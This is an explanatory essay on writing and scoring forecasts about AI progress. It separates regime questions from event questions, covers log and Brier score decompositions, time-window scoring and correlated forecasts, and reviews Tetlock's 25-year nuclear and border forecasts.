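The question should also require 28 points in each of the two years rather than 56 points in total. A jump of 56 points followed by a flat year would meet the total, even though the pace had not stayed high. A one-time jump and a faster pace are easy to confuse in practice because they can occur together. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

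Even a carefully written threshold leaves room for dispute. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is just below a doubling, but the interval includes one. METR also warned that the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

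The result also depends on which models count. Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump and no lasting change of pace. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company would publish its own assessment in the coming weeks.

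A question about public models is better here than one about unreleased models, even though it will detect a change later. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check a claim about unreleased models. The question should also specify that the central estimate determines the answer, regardless of the interval around it.

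### Writing events and asking about them twice

Next, the writer lists events that could happen in the new regime but don't have to. For each event, forecasters give one probability if the regime occurs and another if it does not. The table shows a complete ladder, from the regime down to a named system passing a named test. The lower rungs use EBR-bench, a test in which AI systems must learn a complex board game from experience. AI systems still struggled with it in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The probabilities in the table are invented. Forecasters answer by 31 December 2026, and every question has a deadline of 31 December 2028.

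| Question | If the regime occurs | If it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI capability growth at least doubles in both 2027 and 2028, on three of four indicators | – | – | 30% |
| AI systems match practised people on at least three of five listed tests that they fail at the start | 80% | 40% | 52% |
| Some AI system matches practised players on EBR-bench | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| A Gemini model from Google matches practised players on EBR-bench | 70% | 40% | 49% |

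The question writer has to record the practised players' scores before the question opens. The overall probability follows from the other numbers. For any AI system on EBR-bench, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 69%. A forecaster who gives these numbers but answers 80% overall has made a mistake.

If a Gemini model passes, then some AI system has passed, so the probability that a Gemini model passes can't be higher than the probability that some AI system does. No such rule connects the test to the regime. A system could master this game in a slow period, or no system could master it even if progress doubled.

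By the same numbers, if some system passes EBR-bench, the probability of the regime rises from 30% to 0.27/0.69, or 39%, so a pass is only modest evidence for the regime.

Suppose the writer had instead chosen the event "Epoch AI reports that its index rose by 56 points in two years", with a 98% chance if the regime occurs and a 2% chance if it does not. If the event happened, the probability of the regime would rise to about 95%. Such an event only restates the regime, so a forecaster who gets both right has shown only one skill. Conditional probabilities close to 100% and 0% are a warning sign of this problem.

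In METR's survey, this kind of question helped show where experts and superforecasters disagreed. Eight experts on AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that the pace would triple before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. Most of that gap disappeared when both groups assumed that AI systems outdid human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, with medians of 20.5% and 18%. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. For extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probabilities were above 18% and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a tripled pace raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap.

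Part of that gap may come from different readings of the assumption. The experts generally took a tripled pace to imply artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, while the superforecasters were split on this. A condition should therefore spell out what forecasters should assume. Another drawback of conditional forecasts is that the outcome can test only one of each pair. If the pace doesn't double, nobody can check the 90% estimate for EBR-bench.

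Finally, regime and event questions need the same lead time. Otherwise, a better score on one kind might reflect only a shorter wait. To see how both skills change with lead time, a writer can repeat the whole ladder with a deadline at the end of 2030.

### How questions fail in practice

The State of AI Report, a yearly review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, provides many real examples. Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, and a year later the report publicly grades them and explains each verdict. By 2026 it had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% correct, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The forecasts have no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score. The percentages also have no baseline, and the report rejects a coin flip as one because most of its forecasts are about unusual events.

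Some predictions are worded so vaguely that they could hardly fail. State of AI Report predicted that a lab in China would make "a significant research breakthrough" in 2019, and counted this as a hit because Chinese labs had won a video-recognition contest and trained an image model in four minutes. It admitted that it was unclear how to evaluate its forecast that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion". One entry in its *AI predictions for 2027* reads only "AGI 2027", with no definition of artificial general intelligence.

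A forecast's wording can also change before it is scored, which is a small version of defining a regime after the fact. The forecasters' rules forbid editing a forecast after publication. Yet according to their scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened a forecast about a large AI company and a maker of AI chips to "acquires or builds". The forecast counts as a hit partly because large companies were building their own chips.

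Other criteria are clear but don't measure what the writer meant. The forecasters expected investors to put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI alignment organisations" as concern grew that safety work was falling behind. They counted the forecast as correct when Anthropic raised up to $4 billion. But Anthropic also builds some of the most capable models, so the investment met the threshold without showing that safety work was catching up.

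Benchmarks can also become too easy to measure progress. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI systems now take only months to master tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Once scores approach 100%, they can barely rise, so progress may appear to slow when it is actually speeding up. The question should name in advance a replacement test or a person who will choose one.

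Totals can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and as Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth can speed up even if neither company's growth does.

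Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A regime question about revenue would need to cover each company separately.

### Right trend, wrong company or wrong year

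The State of AI Report sums up what its missed predictions had in common as "Timing, more than direction." In 2018, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Its 2023 forecast that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model was also a miss after a year, but later came true.

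The State of AI Report predicted in 2024 that Apple's research would speed up the spread of personal AI that runs on the user's device. Such AI did gain momentum in 2025, but small models from other developers drove it, and in January 2026 Apple agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model to power Siri. The report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* attributes the error to combining two forecasts, what would happen and who would make it happen, and says the second is much harder to predict.

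The authors could have asked whether a given share of new phones would run a language model locally by the end of 2025, and separately whether Apple's research would be the main cause. Their forecast about data centres also combined two claims. Local opposition became a major campaign issue in 2026, but nobody yet knew whether it had swayed the elections. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* therefore records a partial hit, a score that doesn't show which claim was right.

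These cases fit the idea that forecasters predict trends better than names and dates, but they can't establish it. The people who identified the trend in each miss did so after they knew what had happened, and they also chose which misses to explain.

### The retreat to the broad claim

An obvious objection is that if forecasters can be right about the regime and wrong about the event, they can explain away any miss, and no outcome could refute them. A forecaster who named the wrong company can claim to have been right about the trend. If the trend was wrong too, they can claim the direction was right, and if even that was wrong, they can say the forecast was merely early.

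A broad claim earns credit only if the forecaster wrote it down beforehand, with a threshold and a deadline, and it could have failed. By that standard, the State of AI Report gets no credit for the momentum of on-device AI, because it never specified how much momentum would count. The report doesn't claim any credit for this in its grades, and the Apple forecast remains a miss.

Broad claims can fail too. In 2024, State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to roughly $3 billion in 2025, according to its article *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. The prediction had the direction wrong, so there was no broader claim that still held.

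How easily a claim could have failed depends partly on what other people expected. The superforecasters in METR's survey gave a tripled pace an 8% chance, so someone who publicly gave it 60% would be taking a real risk. Question writers can therefore collect probabilities from a few people who disagree with the forecaster and publish these estimates next to the forecast.

Forecasters can legitimately move from dated events to broader claims. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks announced that he would drop his long tables of dated predictions from his yearly updates, partly because few of the dates were still to come. He is keeping five "directional" predictions that he had made a year earlier. He was right to make these before dropping the dated ones, but readers can grade a direction only if he has also said what would count as moving the other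 way.

Writing claims down doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forecaster could file twenty broad claims and later mention only the three that came true. The full list, including deadlines, has to be public from the start. If the State of AI Report had also forecast in 2018 that chips would be part of the trade war by the end of 2022, it would now have a hit with a four-year lead time as well as its one-year miss.

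## How to score the two skills separately

After the deadline for a ladder of questions, a scorer knows whether the regime occurred and which events happened. Averaging the scores for all the questions would mix the two skills again. Using logarithms, the scorer can divide a total score exactly into a part for the regime and a part for the event.

### The log score and its split

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for someone who was certain and right, −0.69 for someone who said 50%, and −4.61 for someone who said 1%. Higher is better, unlike with the Brier score, though many statisticians reverse the sign, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) do in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Both scores are proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

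Suppose the regime R is that the number of open mathematical problems AI solves each year triples and stays that high for two years. The question writer divides mathematics into ten fields, exactly one of which will supply the most solutions if the regime occurs. Event E is that the regime occurs and combinatorics is the leading field. E can't happen outside the regime, so

p(E) = p(R) × p(E given R).

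The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which gives

ln p(E) = ln p(R) + ln p(E given R).

The baseline forecast is a 20% chance for the regime and a 10% chance of leading for each field. Forecaster A gives the regime an 80% chance but has no view about the fields. Forecaster B accepts the baseline's 20% for the regime but gives combinatorics a 50% chance of leading if the regime occurs. The table shows their scores if the regime occurs and combinatorics leads.

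| | p(R) | p(E given R) | p(E) | Regime score | Event score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −1.61 | −2.30 | −3.91 |
| Forecaster A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.22 | −2.30 | −2.53 |
| Forecaster B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −2.30 |

B has the better total score because B gave the event a higher probability than A, 0.10 against 0.08, although only A foresaw the regime. A gained ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, over the baseline, all from the regime forecast, while B gained ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, all from the event forecast.

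The two forecasters also took different risks. If the regime had not occurred, A would have scored ln 0.2, or −1.61, while B and the baseline would have scored ln 0.8, or −0.22. That outcome would not have tested B's forecast about combinatorics. If the regime had occurred but another field had led, A would have kept the whole gain. B, who had given the other nine fields only 50% between them, would have scored 0.59 below the baseline.

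The logarithm is the only function that allows this exact split. Yudkowsky derives it in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* from the requirement that a forecast get the same total score whether a scorer grades each step of a sequence or the sequence as a whole. His example is a light that flashes in different colours. If a forecaster gives green a 60% chance of coming first and blue a 25% chance of following it, the sequence has a 15% chance. The scores for 60% and 25% must therefore add up to the score for 15%, as they do with logarithms.

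Other proper scores can rank forecasters differently depending on how the scorer divides the questions, even when the forecasters' opinions and the outcome stay the same, as Smith and Bickel (2020) showed in *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*. For example, if we treat E as a single yes-or-no question, forecaster A's Brier score is (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85 and B's is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, so B wins. If we score the regime and the event separately and add the results, A gets 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 and B gets 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89, so A wins.

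A scorer may still use the Brier score for each part. According to *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), a sum of proper scores for separate and conditional questions is itself proper, so forecasters still have no reason to misstate their beliefs. But the scorer should report the score for each part rather than rely on the total. Under the log score, anyone who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can offset that. Forecasters who use it should avoid 0% and 100% unless they mean them literally.

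### When the event can also happen outside the regime

Most interesting events are possible in either regime. The probability of the event is then a sum:

p(E) = p(R) × p(E given R) + p(not R) × p(E given not R).

The logarithm of a sum doesn't separate into parts, but Bayes' theorem gives an exact formula with a correction:

ln p(E) = ln p(R) + ln p(E given R) − ln p(R given E).

The last term is zero when the event can happen only inside the regime, so the formula reduces to the simpler one. In the ladder of questions about the board-game test EBR-bench, the invented forecaster gave a probability of 30% to the regime, 90% to a pass within the regime, and 60% to a pass outside it. The overall probability of a pass was therefore 69%, and the probability of the regime given a pass was 39%. The formula gives −1.20 − 0.11 + 0.94 = −0.37, which is ln 0.69.

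In practice it is easier to score the regime and the event together. Let r stand for what happened to the regime (it occurred or it did not) and e for what happened to the event. The score for the pair is

ln p(r and e) = ln p(r) + ln p(e given r).

This works for all four combinations, and it can distinguish forecasters who get the same score on the event alone. Suppose a second forecaster gives the regime 90%, a pass within it 74%, and a pass outside it 24%. The overall probability of a pass is again 69%. If progress stays slow but a system passes, both forecasters score −0.37 on the event. On the pair, the first scores ln 0.7 + ln 0.6 = −0.87, and the second scores ln 0.1 + ln 0.24 = −3.73. The second forecaster was wrong about both the regime and how much the test depended on it, and the two errors had cancelled out in the 69%.

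### The three parts of the Brier score

With a longer record, a scorer can ask why a forecaster's average score is good or bad. The meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the average Brier score into three parts in 1973, and Tetlock later used the division to study political experts. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, describe it as follows. The scorer groups together all the forecasts with the same stated probability p, and finds the share q of each group that came true. The share of all the events that happened is r. Then

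average Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average of (p − q)², the squared gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened. Resolution is the average of (q − r)², which is large when events happen much more often in some of the forecaster's groups than in others. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), which depends only on the events.

The forecaster who foresees that a quiet decade will give way to a busy one correctly says 10% for every month of the first and 90% for every month of the second, so miscalibration is 0. Across both decades r is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25 and resolution is 0.4², or 0.16, all of which comes from telling the decades apart. Subtracting resolution from uncertainty gives the average score of 0.09.

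Suppose another forecaster can also tell some of the months apart. In the busy decade this person says 100% for 80% of the months and 50% for the rest, and in the quiet decade 0% for 80% of the months and 50% for the rest. All these probabilities are calibrated. Total resolution is now 0.20, of which 0.16 still comes from the difference between the decades and 0.04 comes from differences between months within each decade. Resolution always divides in this way for calibrated forecasts, so we can also use the Brier score to separate foresight about the regime from foresight about its events.

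Someone who misses the shift and keeps forecasting 10% throughout the busy decade averages 0.73. Uncertainty accounts for 0.09 of this and miscalibration for 0.64. A misjudged regime can therefore look like poor calibration about events, with nearly all the errors in the same direction.

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that users can correct miscalibration afterwards. If events that a forecaster puts at 80% happen 60% of the time, a user can read the forecaster's 80% as 60%. Such corrections can't add resolution, because they can't separate cases to which the forecaster gave the same probability. They also rely on past frequencies, so they may fail when the regime changes.

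Uncertainty doesn't measure the forecaster's skill. If 5% of the events in a quiet period happen, someone who forecasts 5% for every event gets an average Brier score of about 0.05. If half the events in the next period happen and the same person forecasts 50% for each, the average rises to 0.25. The forecaster hasn't become worse, so comparing raw Brier scores across regimes is misleading.

The division is also less reliable on small or mixed records. If a forecaster answers ten questions with ten different probabilities, each group contains one forecast, and the share of events that happened in it is either 0% or 100%. Resolution then looks perfect whatever the forecaster knew. Rounding the probabilities into wider groups reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* warns that the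 parts computed from a sample overstate how well the forecasts would score after recalibration.

Mixed topics cause a different problem, which Merkle and Hartman (2018) examined in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. They used data from a four-year tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, with questions on topics such as elections, epidemics and financial markets. Unlike the frequency of rainy days, the frequency with which "the first listed answer" is right has no clear meaning, because it depends on how someone ordered the answers. Merkle and Hartman therefore average the results over many possible orderings. AI questions have the same problem, since "Will a model pass this test?" and "Will this test remain unbeaten?" cover the same outcome but have opposite answers.

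A single regime shift, with its one outcome, gives the scorer nothing to divide.

### Choosing a baseline for each kind of question

Each part of the score needs its own baseline. For a regime question, the scorer can use the frequency of earlier shifts, adjusted for the length of the window. If a field's pace has doubled once in the past ten years, the baseline is roughly 10% for one year, or 19% for two.

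If an event question assumes a regime, its baseline has to assume the same one. Suppose AI systems master 10% of listed tests a year in slow periods and 50% a year in fast ones. A forecaster who assumes a fast period and gives every test a 50% chance shows no knowledge of particular tests. Comparing that forecast with the 10% baseline would credit the forecaster for the regime a second time.

When there are only a few possible outcomes and they recur, their past frequencies are the natural baseline. In the record that Groom and colleagues used, 25% of months were La Niña, 46% were neutral and 29% were El Niño. A forecaster who gives these percentages as the probabilities every month averages −1.06 on the log score, slightly better than the −1.10 from giving each phase a third.

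"No change" is a good baseline in the short run, but it can be misleading about rare shifts. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. The first one would take 50 years on average to occur, and until then people who say about 0% would have better records than people who correctly say 2%.

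The size of the reversal when the change comes depends on the scoring rule. After 49 quiet years, a forecaster who says 2% each year has a total Brier score of 0.02, and one who says 0% has a perfect 0. If catastrophe strikes in year 50, the totals become 0.98 and 1.00, so the correct forecaster leads by only 0.02. The log score distinguishes small probabilities much better. Against a rival who says 0.1% each year, the forecaster who says 2% trails by 0.9 after 49 years and leads by 2.1 after the catastrophe. But even if 2% is the right yearly chance, there is a 36% chance that 50 years will pass without a catastrophe. A quiet record is therefore weak evidence against someone who gives a shift a small yearly chance, though it is no evidence that the person is right.

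Forecasters who rely too much on "no change" can also appear to predict shifts that they only noticed late. Groom and colleagues call this slippage, a tendency in older El Niño forecasts for predicted transitions to lag behind the real ones. In a 60-month record with one change of regime, a rule that repeats the state of three months earlier will be right in 57 months. A forecaster who foresaw the change years ahead but dated it six months too early will be right in only 54. The rule gets the higher average score, even though it gave no warning of the change.

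### Scoring the date

Scoring a forecast against a single deadline doesn't show whether it was a near miss or a complete one. Suppose the question is whether an event will happen by the end of 2029, and it happens during that year. One forecaster was certain it would happen in 2030, and another was certain it would not happen before 2031. Both said 0%, so both get the worst possible Brier score of 1.

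Asking about several deadlines helps distinguish the two forecasters. With deadlines at the end of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030, the forecaster who was certain of 2030 states 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%. The right answers were no, no, yes and yes, so this forecaster's Brier scores add up to 1. The other forecaster states 0% four times and gets a total of 2. A forecaster who said 10%, 30%, 60% and 80% gets 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.30.

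The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to every possible deadline. If F(t) is the stated probability that the event will have happened by time t, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − x(t))² dt,

where x(t) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. It is the Brier score added up over all deadlines, and lower is better. For someone who names one date with certainty, it equals the error in years. An event that may never happen needs a last deadline, after which the scorer stops counting.

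Statisticians disagree about whether a forecast should get credit for being close. Waghmare and Ziegel see it as an advantage of the CRPS that forecasts score better when they put more probability near the outcome. Under the log score, a forecaster who gave the actual date a very low probability scores badly, even if the rest of the forecast was close. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that the CRPS favours outcomes near the middle of a forecast, regardless of how much probability the forecaster put there.

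Suppose a forecaster thinks a result will come either in 2027, if a current project works, or in 2035, after a replacement is built. The forecaster gives each year 50%, spread evenly over the year. If the result comes in the middle of 2027, the CRPS is 2.04. If it comes in the middle of 2031, which the forecaster had ruled out, the CRPS is slightly better, at 1.92, but the log score is minus infinity. The CRPS suits someone who wants to know roughly when to be ready, while the log score suits someone testing whether the forecaster understood the possible routes.

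Tolerance windows are a simpler way to score near misses. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) uses two versions. One gives full credit for any error up to a limit c and no credit beyond it. The other gives 1 − |error|/c, or zero if that is negative. With a limit of one year, a forecast that is eleven months off gets full credit in the first version and 0.08 in the second.

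A wider window raises any forecaster's score, even a guesser's, so the baseline needs the same window. In *Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events* (2025), a model's score on one dataset rose from 0.06 with a 10-second window to 0.46 with a 20-minute one, while the score for random guessing rose only from 0 to 0.10. On another dataset, events filled 57% of the time, and random guessing scored above 0.7 on every measure that used windows. Guesses about AI also score well in busy periods. If notable results arrive at random, averaging one every two months, any date has a 95% chance of falling within three months of one.

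### The double penalty

A specific forecast that gets the timing slightly wrong can score worse than a forecast that nothing will happen. Suppose a forecaster was certain that a breakthrough would come in the second quarter of a year, and it came in the third. If each quarter is scored separately, the forecaster is wrong about both quarters, and the Brier scores add up to 2. Someone who was certain that no breakthrough would come gets 1, and someone who said 25% for each quarter gets 0.75.

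Meteorologists call this the double penalty. In an example from *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), a storm forecast that is off by 10 km counts as both a false alarm and a miss. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that detailed weather forecasts suffer more from this effect than blurry, less realistic ones.

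Weather researchers reduce the penalty by scoring neighbourhoods instead of points. The thunderstorm researchers draw a square about 33 km wide around each point, then record whether it contains a forecast storm and whether it contains a real one. A square with both is a hit, a square with only a forecast storm is a false alarm, and a square with only a real storm is a miss. The score is hits / (hits + false alarms + misses).

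The same method works for time. If each quarter's neighbourhood includes the quarters on either side, the forecast for the second quarter covers the first three quarters, and the breakthrough in the third covers the last three. That gives two hits, one false alarm and one miss, for a score of 0.5. Without neighbourhoods the score would be 0, the same as for someone who predicted nothing.

Another common measure, the Fractions Skill Score, compares the share of each neighbourhood where rain was forecast with the share where it fell. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* says that neighbourhoods prevent the double penalty only for displacements smaller than the neighbourhood. According to *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026), the score still gives some advantage to forecasts that are too uniform.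 The usual pass mark is also unreliable because forecasts below it can have considerable skill. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023) proposes comparing the score with that of random forecasts instead.

Reporting an AI forecast's score at several window sizes, each with a random baseline, can help separate the two skills. If a forecaster beats random guesses only when the window is two years or wider, they may have foreseen a period of activity but not the dates within it. A single window chosen after the outcome would hide this.

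### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually judge forecasters after something dramatic has happened, which favours those who predict drama all the time. Suppose breakthroughs happen in two years out of twenty, and a forecaster puts the chance of a breakthrough at 90% every year. Judged only on the two breakthrough years, the forecaster has an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Over all twenty years the average is 0.73, far worse than the 0.09 from saying 10% every time.

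*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each varying randomly around a mean that changed from case to case. Two forecasters knew the mean in every case. The best forecaster predicted it, while the "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the best forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the best forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. A skilled forecaster can therefore score worse than a reckless one when critics look only at extreme outcomes.

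The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When knowing the mean was almost enough to predict the outcome, the best forecaster did best even on the extreme cases. Regime shifts in AI are probably closer to the opposite situation, where good forecasters can often say little more than that a shift is possible.

Critics who select cases by outcome also tend to misjudge honest forecasters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that extreme events will seem under-predicted even when the forecasts were well calibrated. If a critic takes all the days given a 10% chance of rain and looks only at the wet ones, every forecast will look too low. Selecting cases by forecast avoids this problem. For example, a critic can fairly collect all the years that someone gave a 90% chance of a breakthrough and count how many had one.

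A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if the regime occurs, and a scorer grades it only in that case. This differs from selecting cases by outcome because the forecaster knew the condition when stating the probability. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) shows that such a score is proper. If the scorer instead asks for the overall chance that a system passes EBR-bench but counts the answer only if the regime occurs, a forecaster who believes 69% overall and 90% within the regime would do best by answering 90%. In general, as Lerch and colleagues explain, scoring only certain outcomes encourages forecasters to state their beliefs as if one of those outcomes were certain to occur.

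The regime forecast has to count in every case, including those where nothing happened. Lerch and colleagues discuss two scores that fit this rule. The conditional likelihood score measures only the forecast of the event given the regime, and is zero if the regime doesn't occur. The censored likelihood score also covers the probability of the regime, whether or not it occurs. Subtracting the conditional score from the censored score leaves the score for the regime, which reproduces the split for forecasters A and B. In the simulation, both scores put the best forecaster back ahead of the extremist.

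Researchers sometimes have good reasons to look only at extremes. Yang and colleagues measured how far ahead a model could predict each burst in a turbulent fluid. A model biased towards bursts would have done well on that measure, but they had trained theirs to reproduce the whole flow, not to score well on bursts. They also set a demanding baseline, the best CRPS that the long-run average could achieve for any burst. By contrast, a person who wants to be remembered for calling the next breakthrough has an incentive to predict breakthroughs too often.

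### Many events, one regime

If a forecaster's forty correct event forecasts all depended on the same regime, they may provide little more evidence of skill than one or two independent forecasts would.

Suppose a scorer averages the results of n questions, each with variance σ² (a measure of how much the score varies by chance), and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is nσ² from the questions themselves plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

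σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For independent questions, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The n correlated questions are therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 40/20.5, or about two. With a correlation of 0.1, it comes to about eight. Adding questions soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand questions are still worth only two.

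A correlation of 0.5 is moderate for events that share a regime. Suppose a fast regime and a slow one are equally likely, and each event has a 90% chance of happening in the fast regime and a 10% chance in the slow one. The correlation between any two events is then 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, where 0.16 and 0.25 are the resolution and uncertainty from the example of the two decades. If a forecaster gives every event a 90% chance, the scores have the same correlation, and forty of them carry about as much information as one and a half independent scores. A long list of misses can therefore come from one misjudgement of the pace.

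Forecasts with long lead times can overlap even when their subjects differ. If someone makes a five-year forecast every January, each forecast shares four years of unexpected developments with the next. Twenty of these forecasts cover only about five separate five-year periods. Lerch and colleagues therefore adjust for correlation between the score differences at nearby dates when they compare two forecasters.

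Given that the regime occurred, the outcomes of the forty events may be mostly independent of one another. Forty forecasts conditional on the regime could then provide nearly as much evidence of skill at picking events as forty independent forecasts, but they would still test skill at foreseeing the regime only once.

A scorer should count the regime forecast only once. Forecaster A gained 1.39 by giving the regime 80% instead of 20%. If the list had included forty events that could happen only within the regime, and all had happened, adding up the unsplit scores would have counted that gain forty times, for a total of 55.

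In the tournament that Merkle and Hartman studied, competitors updated their probabilities every day, and some questions stayed open for months while others closed within a week. The organisers averaged the daily scores for each question before averaging across questions, so that a long question counted no more than a short one. A scorer of forecasts about AI can likewise average the event scores within each regime and then average across regimes, which also makes it obvious how few regimes the record contains.

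## What tests at long lead times have found

Few long-range forecasts include the probabilities that these scoring methods require, and Muehlhauser found that many older ones were too vague to check. The main exception began in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a small group of forecasters how likely various countries were to become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He repeated the exercise in 1997 and added questions about national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored them.

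### Twenty-five-year forecasts of bombs and borders

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years, they gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they had worked or published on the subject. Across the two years, there were 15 specialists in nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons) and nine in borders.

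India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the answer was "yes" for 5 of the 42 questions about the next 25 years, or 12%. For borders, the answer was "yes" for 9 of 40, or 23%. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline gives every question in a window the same probability, the frequency of change in that window. It is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

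| Subject and lead time | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all lead times, specialists in proliferation did better than everyone else, averaging 0.034 against 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better than the rest, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, a difference well within chance. Both groups were well calibrated on both subjects, but the proliferation specialists were better at telling which changes would happen. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%.

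The forecasters' error grew 2.5 times as fast with lead time on borders as on proliferation. Longer windows contain more changes, which worsens any forecaster's Brier score, but that does not explain the difference, because the baseline's error rose by 0.08 on both subjects between 5 and 25 years. Over the same range, the forecasters' average error rose by 0.04 on proliferation and 0.09 on borders. They went from slightly behind the baseline to ahead of it on proliferation, while their lead on borders shrank from about 0.03 to 0.02.

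Accuracy depended more on the subject than on the lead time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply by Tetlock and colleagues to three commentaries, compared places where a change happened with places where it did not. At 25 years, the proliferation specialists gave the higher probability to the place that changed in 97% of pairs. For borders, the figure was 86% at five years.

One of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, attributes this to "causal regularity". Building a bomb takes a known set of steps, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. He expects expertise to help most when the causes are regular but not obvious to everyone. He also finds that the effect of economic development on whether a country becomes a democracy is easier to forecast at long range than at short range, as we would expect of a slow driver.

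Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suggests that non-specialists relied too much on the theory that threatened states arm themselves. The forecasts fit this explanation only loosely. Non-specialists gave higher probabilities than specialists to Saudi Arabia (14% versus 6%) and Taiwan (7% versus 1%), but specialists gave slightly higher probabilities to Iran and Germany.

Most forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the window grew. If the risk is constant, someone who gives a change a 10% chance over five years should give it 41% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more ended up below the figure this implies. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

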